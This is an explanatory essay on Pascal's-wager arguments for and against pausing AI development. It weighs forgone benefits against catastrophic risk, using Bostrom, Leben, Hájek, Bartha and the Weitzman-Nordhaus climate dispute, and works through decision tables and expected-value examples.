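# Pascal's-wager reasoning about pausing AI: how to weigh the cost of not developing a possible technology

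## Pascal's wager and the cost of not building something

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, whatever the odds that God exists. People have since applied the same form of argument, known as Pascal's wager, to nuclear weapons, climate change and genetic engineering. It now appears on both sides of the debate over pausing AI development. Some people hold that humanity must build a technology once it knows the technology is possible, because the benefits lost by forgoing it are unbounded, or at least large enough to justify almost any risk. Others hold that humanity must not build the same technology, because the catastrophe it might cause is unbounded. Both arguments are Pascalian, meaning that the size of a possible outcome settles the choice almost regardless of its probability.

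### Pascal's argument

In *Pensées*, his notes for an unfinished defence of Christianity, Pascal writes that reason cannot tell us whether God exists, and he compares the question to a coin spinning at an infinite distance. An imagined opponent replies that it is then sensible not to bet. Pascal answers, "you must wager. It is not optional." Someone who puts the question off lives as an unbeliever in the meantime, which amounts to betting against God.

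Pascal first answers that someone who bets on God gains everything if he wins and is no worse off if he loses. The opponent reasonably objects that he might be staking too much, since a religious life means giving up some worldly pleasures. Pascal replies that at even odds a player might well stake one life to win two, and would be foolish not to stake one life to win three. Because his wager offers an infinity of happy life for a finite stake, the odds don't have to be even, and any finite chance of winning is enough to justify the bet.

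The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets this last version out as a table of two choices and two possible states of the world. In terms of belief and unbelief it looks like this:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | Some finite value |
| Do not believe | Some finite value | Some finite value |

Scholars disagree about what belongs in the lower left cell. Some read Pascal as threatening damnation there, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* accordingly enters an infinite punishment. The argument works without that punishment, because one infinite cell is enough given how decision theorists combine values with probabilities.

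The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a game that costs one dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player gains two dollars on heads and loses one on tails, so the expected value is (2 × ½) − (1 × ½), or fifty cents, and he should play. If the prize drops to two dollars, the expected value is zero and it makes no difference whether he plays.

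Now raise the prize instead. With a stake of one dollar and a prize of three, the game is worth playing at any chance of winning better than one in three. With a prize of a million dollars, a chance better than one in a million will do. The chance the player needs shrinks as the prize grows, and when the prize is infinite there is no lower limit left except zero itself. Writing *p* for the probability that God exists, and *a*, *b* and *c* for the finite cells of the table:

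Expected value of believing = (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *a*) = ∞

Expected value of not believing = (*p* × *b*) + ((1 − *p*) × *c*) = a finite number

If the reward is infinite, it does not matter whether the probability *p* is a half or one in a trillion. Many philosophers, however, deny that an infinite value belongs in a decision table.

The argument also works almost as well when the prize is enormous but finite. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, traces similar reasoning back to the Christian writer Arnobius around the year 300, and quotes the English theologian William Chillingworth, who asked in 1638 what man would not spend a penny on "any little hope" of gaining a hundred thousand pounds. At the old rate of 240 pence to the pound, that bet is worth taking at any chance better than one in 24 million. But a finite prize, unlike an infinite one, requires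 somebody to estimate the probability, because the bet is a bad one if the probability is low enough.

### The cost of not building

Applying this argument to technology requires the economic idea of opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that a chooser gives up. Henderson, an economist, gives the example of a student at a state college whose tuition is $4,000 a year and whose government subsidy is $8,000. The student could have earned $20,000 by working that year, so the true cost of the year is $32,000. The student bears $24,000 of this in tuition and forgone wages.

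Henderson leaves room and board out of the opportunity cost of college because the student has to eat and sleep somewhere whether or not he enrols. Likewise, the opportunity cost of not building a technology includes the cures and wealth it would have produced, but only to the extent that people would not have got them by other means. If ordinary medical research would have found a cure in the same year, that cure is not part of the cost.

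The losses can still look enormous. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Counting minds running on computers as well raises the estimate to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

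Numbers like these lead easily to an argument we might call the forgone-benefit wager, which goes as follows. We know this technology is possible. If we build it and it goes well, the benefits are unbounded, or too large to compare with anything we have now. If we never build it, we lose all of them for certain. The harm it might do is limited. So we must build it, even if success is unlikely.

Bostrom argued instead that if there is any chance of losing all those future lives, a utilitarian who cares about them should put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of some decades would waste a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of such a permanent loss by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

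### The same form with the opposite conclusion

In the precautionary wager, the enormous stake is instead that the technology might destroy us. That loss would be unbounded, while the technology's benefits are finite, so the wager's conclusion is that we must not build it, even if disaster is unlikely. Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) gives the argument three premises: a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit; the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss; and there is a plausible chance that it will happen.

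| | Forgone-benefit wager | Precautionary wager |
|---|---|---|
| The enormous stake | Benefits lost if nobody builds it | Catastrophe if somebody builds it |
| What the argument treats as limited | The harm of building | The benefits of building |
| Probability it needs | Any real chance of success | Any real chance of disaster |
| Conclusion | Build | Do not build |

Each wager's result depends on putting a very large number in one cell of the decision table and modest numbers in the others. The form of the reasoning doesn't determine which cell gets the large number. Matheson, in *The sublime rhetoric of Pascal's wager*, notes the same flexibility in politics, where the writer Jonathan Schell and the American vice-president Dick Cheney used the wager for opposite purposes.

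Leben then fills in both cells. He points out that humanity might also die out because it lacked advanced AI to deal with some other threat. If that is plausible too, there is an infinite loss on each side. He concludes that the two losses cancel and that the ordinary benefits of AI then decide the matter in its favour. The cancelling is doubtful, since infinity minus infinity has no defined value. But his addition seriously weakens the precautionary wager as he first stated it, because someone who says that any plausible chance of extinction is decisive has to apply that rule to not building AI as well.

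The current dispute is about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves the boundary vague because his argument does not depend on where it falls. He responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by saying that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation when forgoing it is also dangerous.

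Neither position is Pascalian in the strict sense, though the two slogans resemble the two wagers. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain, so they don't need an argument that works at tiny probabilities. Bostrom uses finite lifespans and asks how high the risk could be before building stopped being worthwhile. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and in a preface to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that other important factors would affect the best timing all things considered. A critic who dismisses either side's argument as "just Pascal's wager" has usually not checked whether it depends on a tiny probability.

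### What it adds to know that a technology is possible

An atheist who assigns exactly zero probability to God's existence escapes Pascal's wager, because these arguments usually treat zero times infinity as zero. That response seems unavailable for a known-possible technology, meaning one that nobody has built but that existing science gives good reason to think can be built. For superintelligence, the reason usually starts from the human brain, a physical object that already reasons about almost anything. It is a modest inference that machines could do the same, and a further one that they could go far beyond the brain.

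Knowing that a technology is possible does strengthen the argument. Franklin holds that real decision-makers rightly ignore merely imagined possibilities, such as an elephant in the next room, and attend to those with some evidence behind them. Leben makes a similar distinction using the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that one objector feared would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, though none called it impossible, and Leben suggests that it may fall below the threshold for including a risk in the calculation. A technology known to be possible is above that threshold, but the harm it could do may be too. Any evidence that a very powerful system can be built is also evidence that such a system could go wrong.

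Calling a technology "possible" also tends to imply too much, because it may be possible in principle but not attainable by a given date. Physicists have understood for generations that fusion powers the stars, but no power station yet sells electricity from it. Bostrom treated the two questions separately in 2003. His figure for minds on computers relied on technologies that others had already made a strong case were feasible. On timing, he said only that forecasts have such a poor record that nobody could justifiably put the chance of a life-extending breakthrough in our own time below, say, 1 per cent. Even a technology that arrives on time may not be beneficial.

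Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that a technology is possible, gives it a 40 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years if it is possible, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of doing more good than harm if it arrives. The probability of getting the benefit within thirty years is then 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 19 per cent. Scientific knowledge of what is possible mainly affects the first number, but the other two matter more to people who hope to live to see the benefits.

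### Waiting and giving up

Pascal's case also differs in that the gambler cannot change the odds. Whether God exists does not depend on anyone's bet, but the chance that a technology turns out well depends partly on how and when people build it. Waiting is therefore a serious option with its own value.

"Pausing AI" can mean a short pause, a conditional moratorium or abandonment. A short pause has a fixed and limited length. Bostrom favours something like this for many of the cases he models, with developers moving quickly until the capability exists and then stopping briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A conditional moratorium lasts until a condition is met, such as developers showing that they can control the system, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Abandonment is a decision never to develop the technology. These categories can overlap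 in practice. A moratorium whose condition nobody can satisfy amounts to abandonment. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but it is intended as a very long pause if, as Bostrom reads them, they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

The forgone-benefit wager is an argument against abandoning superintelligence, because abandonment would give up all of the benefit, while a pause would give up only part. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-month delay would lead to about 31 million preventable deaths if superintelligence could prevent every death from its first day, which is the most generous assumption. That loss would be terrible but finite, and reducing the risk of catastrophe could outweigh it.

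The first step in judging either wager is to list all the options and outcomes, including the premises its advocates leave unstated, and to test whether the stake is infinite or only very large. The second is to calculate how much risk the benefits would justify. The third is to check the method against past decisions about nuclear weapons, nuclear power and biotechnology before applying it to the proposals for pausing AI.

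## Setting out the options, the outcomes and the hidden premises

People usually state the forgone-benefit wager in a sentence or two, which makes it hard to see where it might go wrong. In full, it has five premises:

1. People can build the technology.
2. Its benefits would be unbounded, or at least enormous.
3. Nothing else would deliver those benefits.
4. If we don't build it now, we lose them.
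5. The risks of building it are smaller than that loss.

Advocates tend to focus mostly on the size of the benefits. They often leave unstated two claims the argument needs, that only the technology would deliver those benefits and that waiting means losing them. The wager also relies on a rule for choosing, normally that we should take the option with the highest expected value, and on a view about whose benefits count.

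The premises need different kinds of evidence. Scientists and engineers can assess whether people can build the technology, while decision theory addresses whether its benefits could be infinite and how to treat tiny probabilities. Calculating the break-even risk (the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building have equal expected value) is a way to compare the dangers with the benefits. The histories of nuclear weapons, nuclear power and biotechnology provide evidence on whether substitutes turn up and whether rivals build what one country chooses not to build.

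### Three versions of the stake

"Unbounded" can mean literally infinite, but often it means only that nobody knows the upper limit. The benefits of a technology that uses the matter and energy of a finite number of stars are finite, however large. In 2003, Bostrom explicitly set aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. In his 2026 paper, he adds that once we allow such exotic possibilities, people's expected lifespan may be infinite with or without superintelligence. Both rows of the decision table would then contain an infinity, so the infinity would no longer favour building.

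His 2003 estimates are the best-known example of an astronomical but finite stake. The more cautious estimate starts from the 10²³ people that the Virgo Supercluster could support at a time. If each person lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. Dividing that by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, the source of the figure "more than ten trillion".

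For minds running on computers, Bostrom uses an estimate that machinery around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. At his figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain, each star could run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster's 10¹³ stars could run 10³⁸. Dividing again by the number of seconds in a century gives roughly 10²⁹ lives a second. He doesn't insist on the exact figures, but he does assume that these lives would be worth living, that the value of lives adds up however many there are, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. He thinks a weaker form of the last two assumptions would be enough.

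Even so, Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed. He doesn't explain how he concludes that cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, but his reasoning can be reconstructed easily. Suppose the stars remain usable for a billion years, which is at the low end of the "billions" he mentions. On the cautious estimate, the supercluster could then support a total of about 10³⁰ lives. A ten-year delay would lose about 10²² of them, or one in a hundred million, whereas extinction would lose them all.

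Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a hundredth of the total, so if a billion years are available, it justifies a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's figure is over ten million because more than a billion years are available. People who quote the lives lost per second as a reason to hurry leave out this second half of the argument. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but many later writers use it for the loss from extinction.

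By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is too small a change for anyone to measure. Taken literally, this makes the case for caution Pascalian again, because a person could defend almost any pause by guessing that it would lower the risk by that much, or oppose it by guessing that it would raise the risk by as much.

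All of this takes the impersonal view, on which the lives of all possible future people count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count. Bostrom considered this view too in 2003. He reasoned that if nobody then alive could live long enough to benefit from settling other stars, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people on Earth. He called this a large disaster, but on the same broad scale as world poverty and disease. If some living people might survive long enough to benefit, speed becomes much more important, because a technology that arrives after they die can't help them. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

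The difference is easiest to see by comparing the losses from a ten-year delay under each version. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, out of a world population of just over eight billion. The table rests on the generous assumption that the technology would have prevented all of these deaths.

| Stake | Cost of never building | Cost of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
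| Infinite value | Infinite | None, if the reward is still infinite afterwards |
| All future lives in the supercluster | About 10³⁰ lives | About 10²² lives, or one part in a hundred million |
| People alive now | All the extra years of life they would have gained | Up to 620 million deaths, or about one person in thirteen |

The strongest argument against a pause, as opposed to abandonment, therefore rests on the smallest of these stakes. It is a mistake to combine the size of the loss in the astronomical version with the urgency of the version about living people.

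Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are alive now, and this has drawn strong criticism. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction very uncharacteristic of a writer whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. The restriction is less of a departure than Haggstrom suggests, given the passage from 2003. His other objections are harder to answer. Many people alive now care about what happens to humanity after they die, so a calculation that leaves this out omits something that matters to the people it is supposed to serve. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another, and suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancel out. But Haggstrom points out that this discussion covers only people who are already alive.

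He also wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A table of expected values doesn't include consent. Most people could refuse a gamble even if it had a high expected value for everyone.

When readers of the online posting made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that governments in practice care about an even narrower group. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means nobody can treat the paper's result as a recommendation on its own.

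### What happens if nobody builds it

The size of the loss depends on what would happen otherwise, as well as on how good the technology is. Imagine a disease that kills a million people a year, and an engineered microbe that would end it tomorrow. If we never release the microbe and nothing else changes, we would lose fifty million lives over the next fifty years. We would lose thirty million if ordinary medicine will find a cure in thirty years, and five million if a rival laboratory will release the same microbe in five years.

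Bostrom rightly objects to comparing a technology with a world in which nothing goes wrong, as its opponents often do. If we forgo superintelligence, the 170,000 deaths a day will continue, and so will the risk of catastrophe, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Any account of abstaining has to include this background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that people face if nobody builds the technology.

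But background risk can also fall. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The calculation doesn't account for better medicine over those 40 years.

Several readers of Bostrom's online posting objected to this baseline's premise that nothing other than superintelligence would deliver the benefits. One asked why he had modelled the progress of safety research in such detail without giving any probability that biotechnology would greatly extend lives in the next few decades. Another called the choice between superintelligence and no comparable progress a false dichotomy, because other technology, including less autonomous kinds of AI, could bring very ambitious benefits. A third complained that if we assume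 only AI can provide immortality, it follows trivially that we should gamble everything on AI.

Bostrom considers this possibility and gives an example of how much it would matter. Suppose we became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years to build superintelligence would then expose people to about as much risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now (five years at the present rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it). Most people could reasonably wait while researchers made the technology safer.

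He thinks such a fall in death rates is unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. If death rates do change dramatically around the time superintelligence becomes possible, he expects them to rise, perhaps because near-superintelligent systems help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. In reply to readers, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait for people alive now. So would progress in cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. He added that longevity research has made slow progress so far and that almost nobody signs up for cryonics.

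The critics seem right that the probability of other routes belongs in the main calculation. They should also give an estimate, since a treatment that might exist in 2050 doesn't help someone who is dying this year. The point about clinical trials applies to both sides. In Bostrom's basic models, death rates drop as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully, but its treatments would presumably also need time for testing and manufacturing, unless it found a way to shorten both.

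His comparison with a heart patient depends on the same assumption about the baseline. A patient should think differently about a dangerous operation if there is good reason to expect a safe drug next year, or if the condition is getting worse faster than the doctors expected.

### If someone will build it anyway

Advocates of building often add that someone will build the technology whatever we do. The physicist Edward Teller argued similarly about the hydrogen bomb. An advocate can use this claim or the claim that we would lose everything by abstaining, but each undermines the other. If a rival is certain to build the technology, the world gets its benefits anyway, perhaps a few years late. And if the world will get the benefits only from us, nobody else is going to build it.

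We are usually uncertain what rivals will do. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival builds an equally good version soon after we decline to. The expected loss from abstaining is then only about a tenth of the benefits, plus whatever people lose by waiting for the rival. A tenth of an enormous number is still enormous, so this does not refute the wager, but the more confident an advocate is that the technology is inevitable, the smaller the loss he can attribute to abstaining.

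The precautionary wager is weakened in the same way if others would build the technology anyway. If a rival is 90 per cent likely to build an equally dangerous version, our refusal removes only about a tenth of the danger. People who want one country to abandon a technology need to explain why others would follow.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "we". In "we would lose everything", it usually means humanity. In "someone else will build it", the implied "we" is one company or country, which might lose money, influence or military advantage if a rival got there first. Those losses can be serious, and a government may reasonably care about them, but they are ordinary competitive losses, not the loss of the technology's unbounded value to humanity.

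The best reply is that it matters who builds the technology and how, and a pause could change both for the worse without stopping the technology. Bostrom says a pause could backfire by moving AI work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push development into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Countries that had signed a treaty might cheat and continue in secret.

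This is a serious argument, but it differs from the forgone-benefit wager. We now stand to lose the difference between our version and the rival's, so we have to estimate how much safer ours would be. We also have to ask whether building first would stop the rival from building at all. If it wouldn't, the world gets both versions and their combined risks. A developer that cuts safety testing to win the race may also lose the safety advantage that justified racing.

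The same list from Bostrom includes the opposite danger, that a pause becomes a permanent ban and the benefits never arrive. He avoids contradicting himself by treating pauses differently depending on who imposes them. If the leading developer slows down on its own, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so there is little danger of losing the technology for good. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it comes from a political movement that treats the idea of superintelligence as shameful. A strictly enforced international ban carries the greatest danger of permanent loss, because development could not continue anywhere. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in the countries least willing to cooperate.

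An objection to a pause has to fit the particular pause being proposed. It makes little sense to warn that a single company's six-month delay will deprive humanity of superintelligence forever, or that a global ban nobody can evade will let a rival take the lead. When nobody knows how well a treaty would work, a critic can reasonably worry about both outcomes, but should divide the probability between them.

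### Filling in the table

The engineered microbe can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The disease kills a million people a year, and ordinary medicine will find a cure in thirty years. The microbe would end the disease at once, but it might mutate and kill 500 million people. The chance of that accident is 4 per cent if we release the microbe now, and ten years of testing would reduce it to 1 per cent. A careless rival could release its own version in five years, with a 10 per cent chance of the same accident. It would not do so if we had already ended the disease. The table counts deaths over the next fifty years.

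| Option, and what the rival does | Deaths from the disease | Expected deaths from an accident | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 20 million | 20 million |
| Pause for ten years, then build; the rival also waits | 10 million | 5 million | 15 million |
| Abandon; the rival also abstains | 30 million | 0 | 30 million |
| Pause or abandon; the rival builds in five years | 5 million | 50 million | 55 million |

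If we had listed only building and abandoning, with no rival, building would have been the better option, with 20 million deaths rather than 30 million. Adding the pause changes the answer. Changing the baseline does too. If ordinary medicine were only twelve years from a cure, abandoning the microbe would lead to 12 million deaths and would be the best option.

If we hold back and a careless rival builds the technology, expected deaths are 35 million higher than if we build it now. Only five million of those deaths come from the forgone benefit of an earlier cure, and the other 30 million come from the rival's carelessness.

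Whether to pause then depends on how likely the rival is to build anyway. If that probability is *r*, the expected number of deaths from pausing, in millions, is 15 × (1 − *r*) + 55 × *r*, or 15 + 40*r*. This is lower than the 20 million expected from building now only if *r* is less than one in eight. If the rival were as careful as we are, with a 4 per cent chance of an accident, the expected deaths if it built in five years would be 25 million instead of 55 million, and pausing would be worthwhile as long as the rival was more likely than not to wait.

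## Testing infinite stakes and tiny probabilities

The options in the engineered-microbe table could be ranked because every entry was a finite number of deaths. In the strongest form of the forgone-benefit wager, the entry for a successful technology is infinite and all the others are finite. This infinite entry makes the options impossible to rank, even though it seems to make an overwhelming case for building.

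### Why a pause scores as well as building at once

Pascal assumed that only betting on God has infinite expected value. The philosopher Duff objected in 1986 that other strategies do too, and Hájek developed the objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). If you toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads, you have a 50% chance of making the bet. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected value as betting on God outright. The same is true if you bet on God only if your lottery ticket wins next week. Hájek adds that anybody might end up betting on God, even someone who worships the devil, so every action has infinite expected value.

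The same thing happens with a technology. Let's say it has a 60 per cent chance of bringing the infinite benefit if we build it now. A ten-year pause would raise that chance to 80 per cent, but there is only a 90 per cent chance that the pause ever ends. If we abandon the technology, there is still a 2 per cent chance that a later generation changes its mind and builds the safer version. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the finite values of the cases in which the benefit never arrives:

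Expected value of building now = (0.6 × ∞) + (0.4 × *a*) = ∞

Expected value of pausing = (0.9 × 0.8 × ∞) + (0.28 × *b*) = ∞

Expected value of abandoning = (0.02 × 0.8 × ∞) + (0.984 × *c*) = ∞

An advocate therefore can't say that pausing or even abandoning the technology has a lower expected value than building it. That would be true only if the chance of anyone building it later were exactly zero, and nobody can guarantee that.

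The natural reply is that a 72 per cent chance of an infinite prize must be better than a 60 per cent chance of it. The philosopher Schlesinger proposed a similar rule for Pascal's wager, that when the prizes are equal, one should choose the act that makes winning most likely. Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that it adds a premise Pascal never used. In the example, the rule also favours the pause over going ahead now. It would favour a pause of a thousand years if that raised the chance of success a little further, because an infinite benefit is still infinite when it comes late.

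### Extinction as a rival infinity

Pascal's decision table includes only one God. Diderot pointed out that there might be others, and a jealous one might punish people who bet on Pascal's. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection. The rival could also be something other than a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* give the example of "supreme pleasure machines" that would provide infinite utility to people whatever they believed.

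For a powerful technology, the rival infinity is extinction. If an endless good future has infinite value, then losing it is an infinite loss. Building might lead to either one, with probabilities *p* and *q*:

Expected value of building = (*p* × ∞) − (*q* × ∞) = ∞ − ∞

Subtracting an infinite expected loss from an infinite expected benefit has no defined result. Multiplying infinity by any nonzero probability gives infinity, so the larger probability can't decide the matter. The result can't be zero either, because we could then subtract ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ and get 1 = 0. For the same reason, the two infinite losses in Leben's Philosophy Now article can't cancel. The expected value of not building is also undefined, since humanity might die out in some other way, or might build the technology later and gain the infinite benefit.

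If small probabilities count as much as large ones, it is easy to find a possible infinite loss on any side of any question. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, borrows an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist regimes to power, which could start a nuclear war. Rendall adds equally unlikely benefits of burning as much fossil fuel as possible. Appalled voters might elect a Green government, or benevolent aliens might save us. If the stakes are infinite, both policies have infinite expected benefits and losses, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. The theory must be flawed, since one policy is plainly more dangerous.

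### Three repairs and what they cost

Most decision theorists avoid the problem by excluding infinite values. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* explains the assumption that rules them out, called continuity. If you prefer a big prize to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, there should be some chance of the big prize that you value at exactly a dollar. An infinite prize violates this assumption because any chance of it above zero is worth far more than a dollar, and a zero chance is worth nothing.

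Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives up continuity and tries to save infinite values by measuring outcomes only against one another. On his definition, a prize is infinitely better than ordinary life if you would give up ordinary life for any chance of the prize, however small, with some stated fallback if you lose. We then score the prize as 1 and every finite outcome as 0. An option's expected score, which he calls its relative utility, is just its probability of leading to the prize. This distinguishes the options that ordinary infinite values could not:

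| Option | Expected value with an infinite prize | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | ∞ | 0.60 |
| Pause, then perhaps build | ∞ | 0.72 |
| Abandon | ∞ | 0.016 |

The method also deals with rival gods who offer the same reward, because it tells you to bet on the more probable one. But it requires someone to defend the probabilities, and the main appeal of Pascal's argument was that nobody had to. It also gives every finite good a score of zero, so no finite good can outweigh a change in the chance of the reward. The 620 million people who might die during a ten-year pause would not count against it if the pause raised the chance of success from 60 per cent to 60.001 per cent.

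The problem gets worse when extinction is an infinite loss as well. Bartha handles damnation, the religious equivalent, by measuring every other outcome against it. We then have to decide how ordinary life compares with the infinite good when the alternative to both is the infinite loss. He tentatively proposes a postulate on which they count the same, because nobody would risk hell to move from an ordinary life to heaven. Applied to a technology, that means choosing whatever makes extinction least likely. Someone who rejects the postulate can score ordinary life as zero instead, and should then choose whatever makes the infinite good most likely. Whether the calculation supports the precautionary wager or the forgone-benefit wager therefore depends on a preference the person already had. In Bartha's view, anyone who calls salvation infinitely valuable already has Pascal's preferences, so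 the argument can show that those preferences are coherent but can't persuade anyone who lacks them.

Another repair is to cap value, so that no outcome counts for more than some fixed amount. Neither an endless utopia nor the loss of one can then outweigh everything else. The drawback is a strange indifference to further improvement near the cap. Someone who rates a future with ten billion happy people at 99.9999 per cent of the maximum would have to refuse a two-in-a-million risk of losing that future, even if taking the risk would make the population a trillion times larger and just as happy. Decision theorists disagree about whether value has such a limit.

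The last and least drastic repair is to say that the stake is huge but finite, which fits technology better than it fits Pascal's theology. It also makes subtraction possible again, so we can compare the chance of a good outcome with the chance of a bad one. But it doesn't by itself make the probabilities matter very much. Hájek and Jackson point out that the wager only has to persuade people who actually exist. Since there are finitely many of them, one assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence, and some finite reward is large enough to persuade even that person. An advocate of a technology can likewise choose a finite payoff large enough to have the same effect as an infinite one.

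### The dismal theorem

A dispute between the economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus shows that it matters a great deal whether a catastrophe is infinitely bad or only enormously bad. In 2009 Weitzman reviewed 22 studies of climate change and warned of a small but significant chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming. He argued, in what he called a "dismal theorem", that such unlikely catastrophes could dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy.

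The mathematics depends on a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. In a simple invented example, there is a one-in-two chance of losing $1 trillion, a one-in-four chance of losing $10 trillion, a one-in-eight chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each loss is ten times the last but half as likely, so it adds five times as much to the expected loss. If the series never ends, the expected loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite. If it stops at some worst outcome, the expected loss is finite, but that outcome accounts for about four-fifths of it despite being the least likely.

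Nordhaus replied that such a catastrophe would require several improbable things to happen together. The climate would have to be unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage from warming unusually severe, and scientists and governments would have to keep ignoring the signs of danger. He also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about all the other infinitely bad things that might happen.

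Weitzman answered with a comparison to fire insurance. One adviser tells you that houses like yours hardly ever burn down, and another tells you that you need full cover. If you find them equally credible, you shouldn't toss a coin to decide between them, because losing an uninsured house would cost you far more than paying for insurance you never use.

In Rendall's example, the insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to you if the house burned down, a net gain of $499,800. You are 60 per cent confident in an adviser who puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and 40 per cent confident in one who puts it at 1 in 1,000.

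Expected gain from insuring = 0.6 × (0.0001 × $499,800) + 0.4 × (0.001 × $499,800) = about $230

This is more than the $200 premium, so the insurance is worth buying. If you had followed the adviser you thought more likely to be right, the expected gain would have been about $50 and you would not have bought it. People arguing about a new technology often make this mistake by trying to establish whose forecast is more probable and then acting as though it were certain.

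Rendall thinks Weitzman meant that a climate catastrophe would be bad enough for a small chance of it to dominate the decision, not that it would be infinitely bad. On that reading, Manson's example doesn't refute Weitzman's argument. Cutting emissions and increasing them might both end in disaster, but if the disaster is only finitely bad, the policy more likely to cause it is worse.

Rendall argues that greenhouse gases have a well-understood causal mechanism, with theory and evidence both suggesting that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. No comparable mechanism connects emissions cuts with nuclear war. Cuts could conceivably lead to war, but so could the droughts and migration that result from not making them. For most choices, he argues, we have no better reason to fear acting than to fear holding back.

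Asking for a mechanism is the most useful idea in the dispute, but it doesn't sharply separate real dangers from imaginary ones. Rendall raises the case of television broadcasts, which might attract aliens who would destroy the Earth, or who would save it from something else. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, which raises the question of whether even a vague hunch that hostile aliens are likelier should decide whether we broadcast. He won't dismiss the question entirely, and suggests that it may sound absurd partly because we are used to television. A mechanism gives us a reason to think that the risk runs more one way than the other, and evidence that could change our minds. A claim that a technology would end disease needs some account of how, just as a claim that it would kill everyone does.

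### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas stated the precautionary wager as a general principle for an age when humanity can use technology to do itself apocalyptic damage. He thought that gambles with humanity's survival set a potentially infinite loss against gains that are usually finite. Since we predict the consequences of technology badly, he proposed that we should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", even when the grounds for hope are as good as the grounds for fear. He required a well-grounded possibility of disaster, not a fearful fantasy.

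Rendall defends the rule without relying on infinite losses. On his reading, Jonas is telling us how to act, not what to believe, so we can follow the rule without thinking that disaster is likely. Rendall gives the example of a doctor who can treat a patient's acne with one of two drugs. One is certain to relieve the acne but won't cure it. The other has a 90 per cent chance of curing it and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. The doctor would be wrong to prescribe the second drug, even though it will probably produce the best result.

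Rendall thinks that someone who cares only about consequences could adopt Jonas's principle as a rule of thumb, although readers usually take Jonas to be rejecting cost-benefit analysis. Calculating the costs and benefits of every apocalyptic gamble would be impractical, and people might take such gambles too lightly if they could argue for each one separately. On this view, we'd get better results by ruling out all such gambles.

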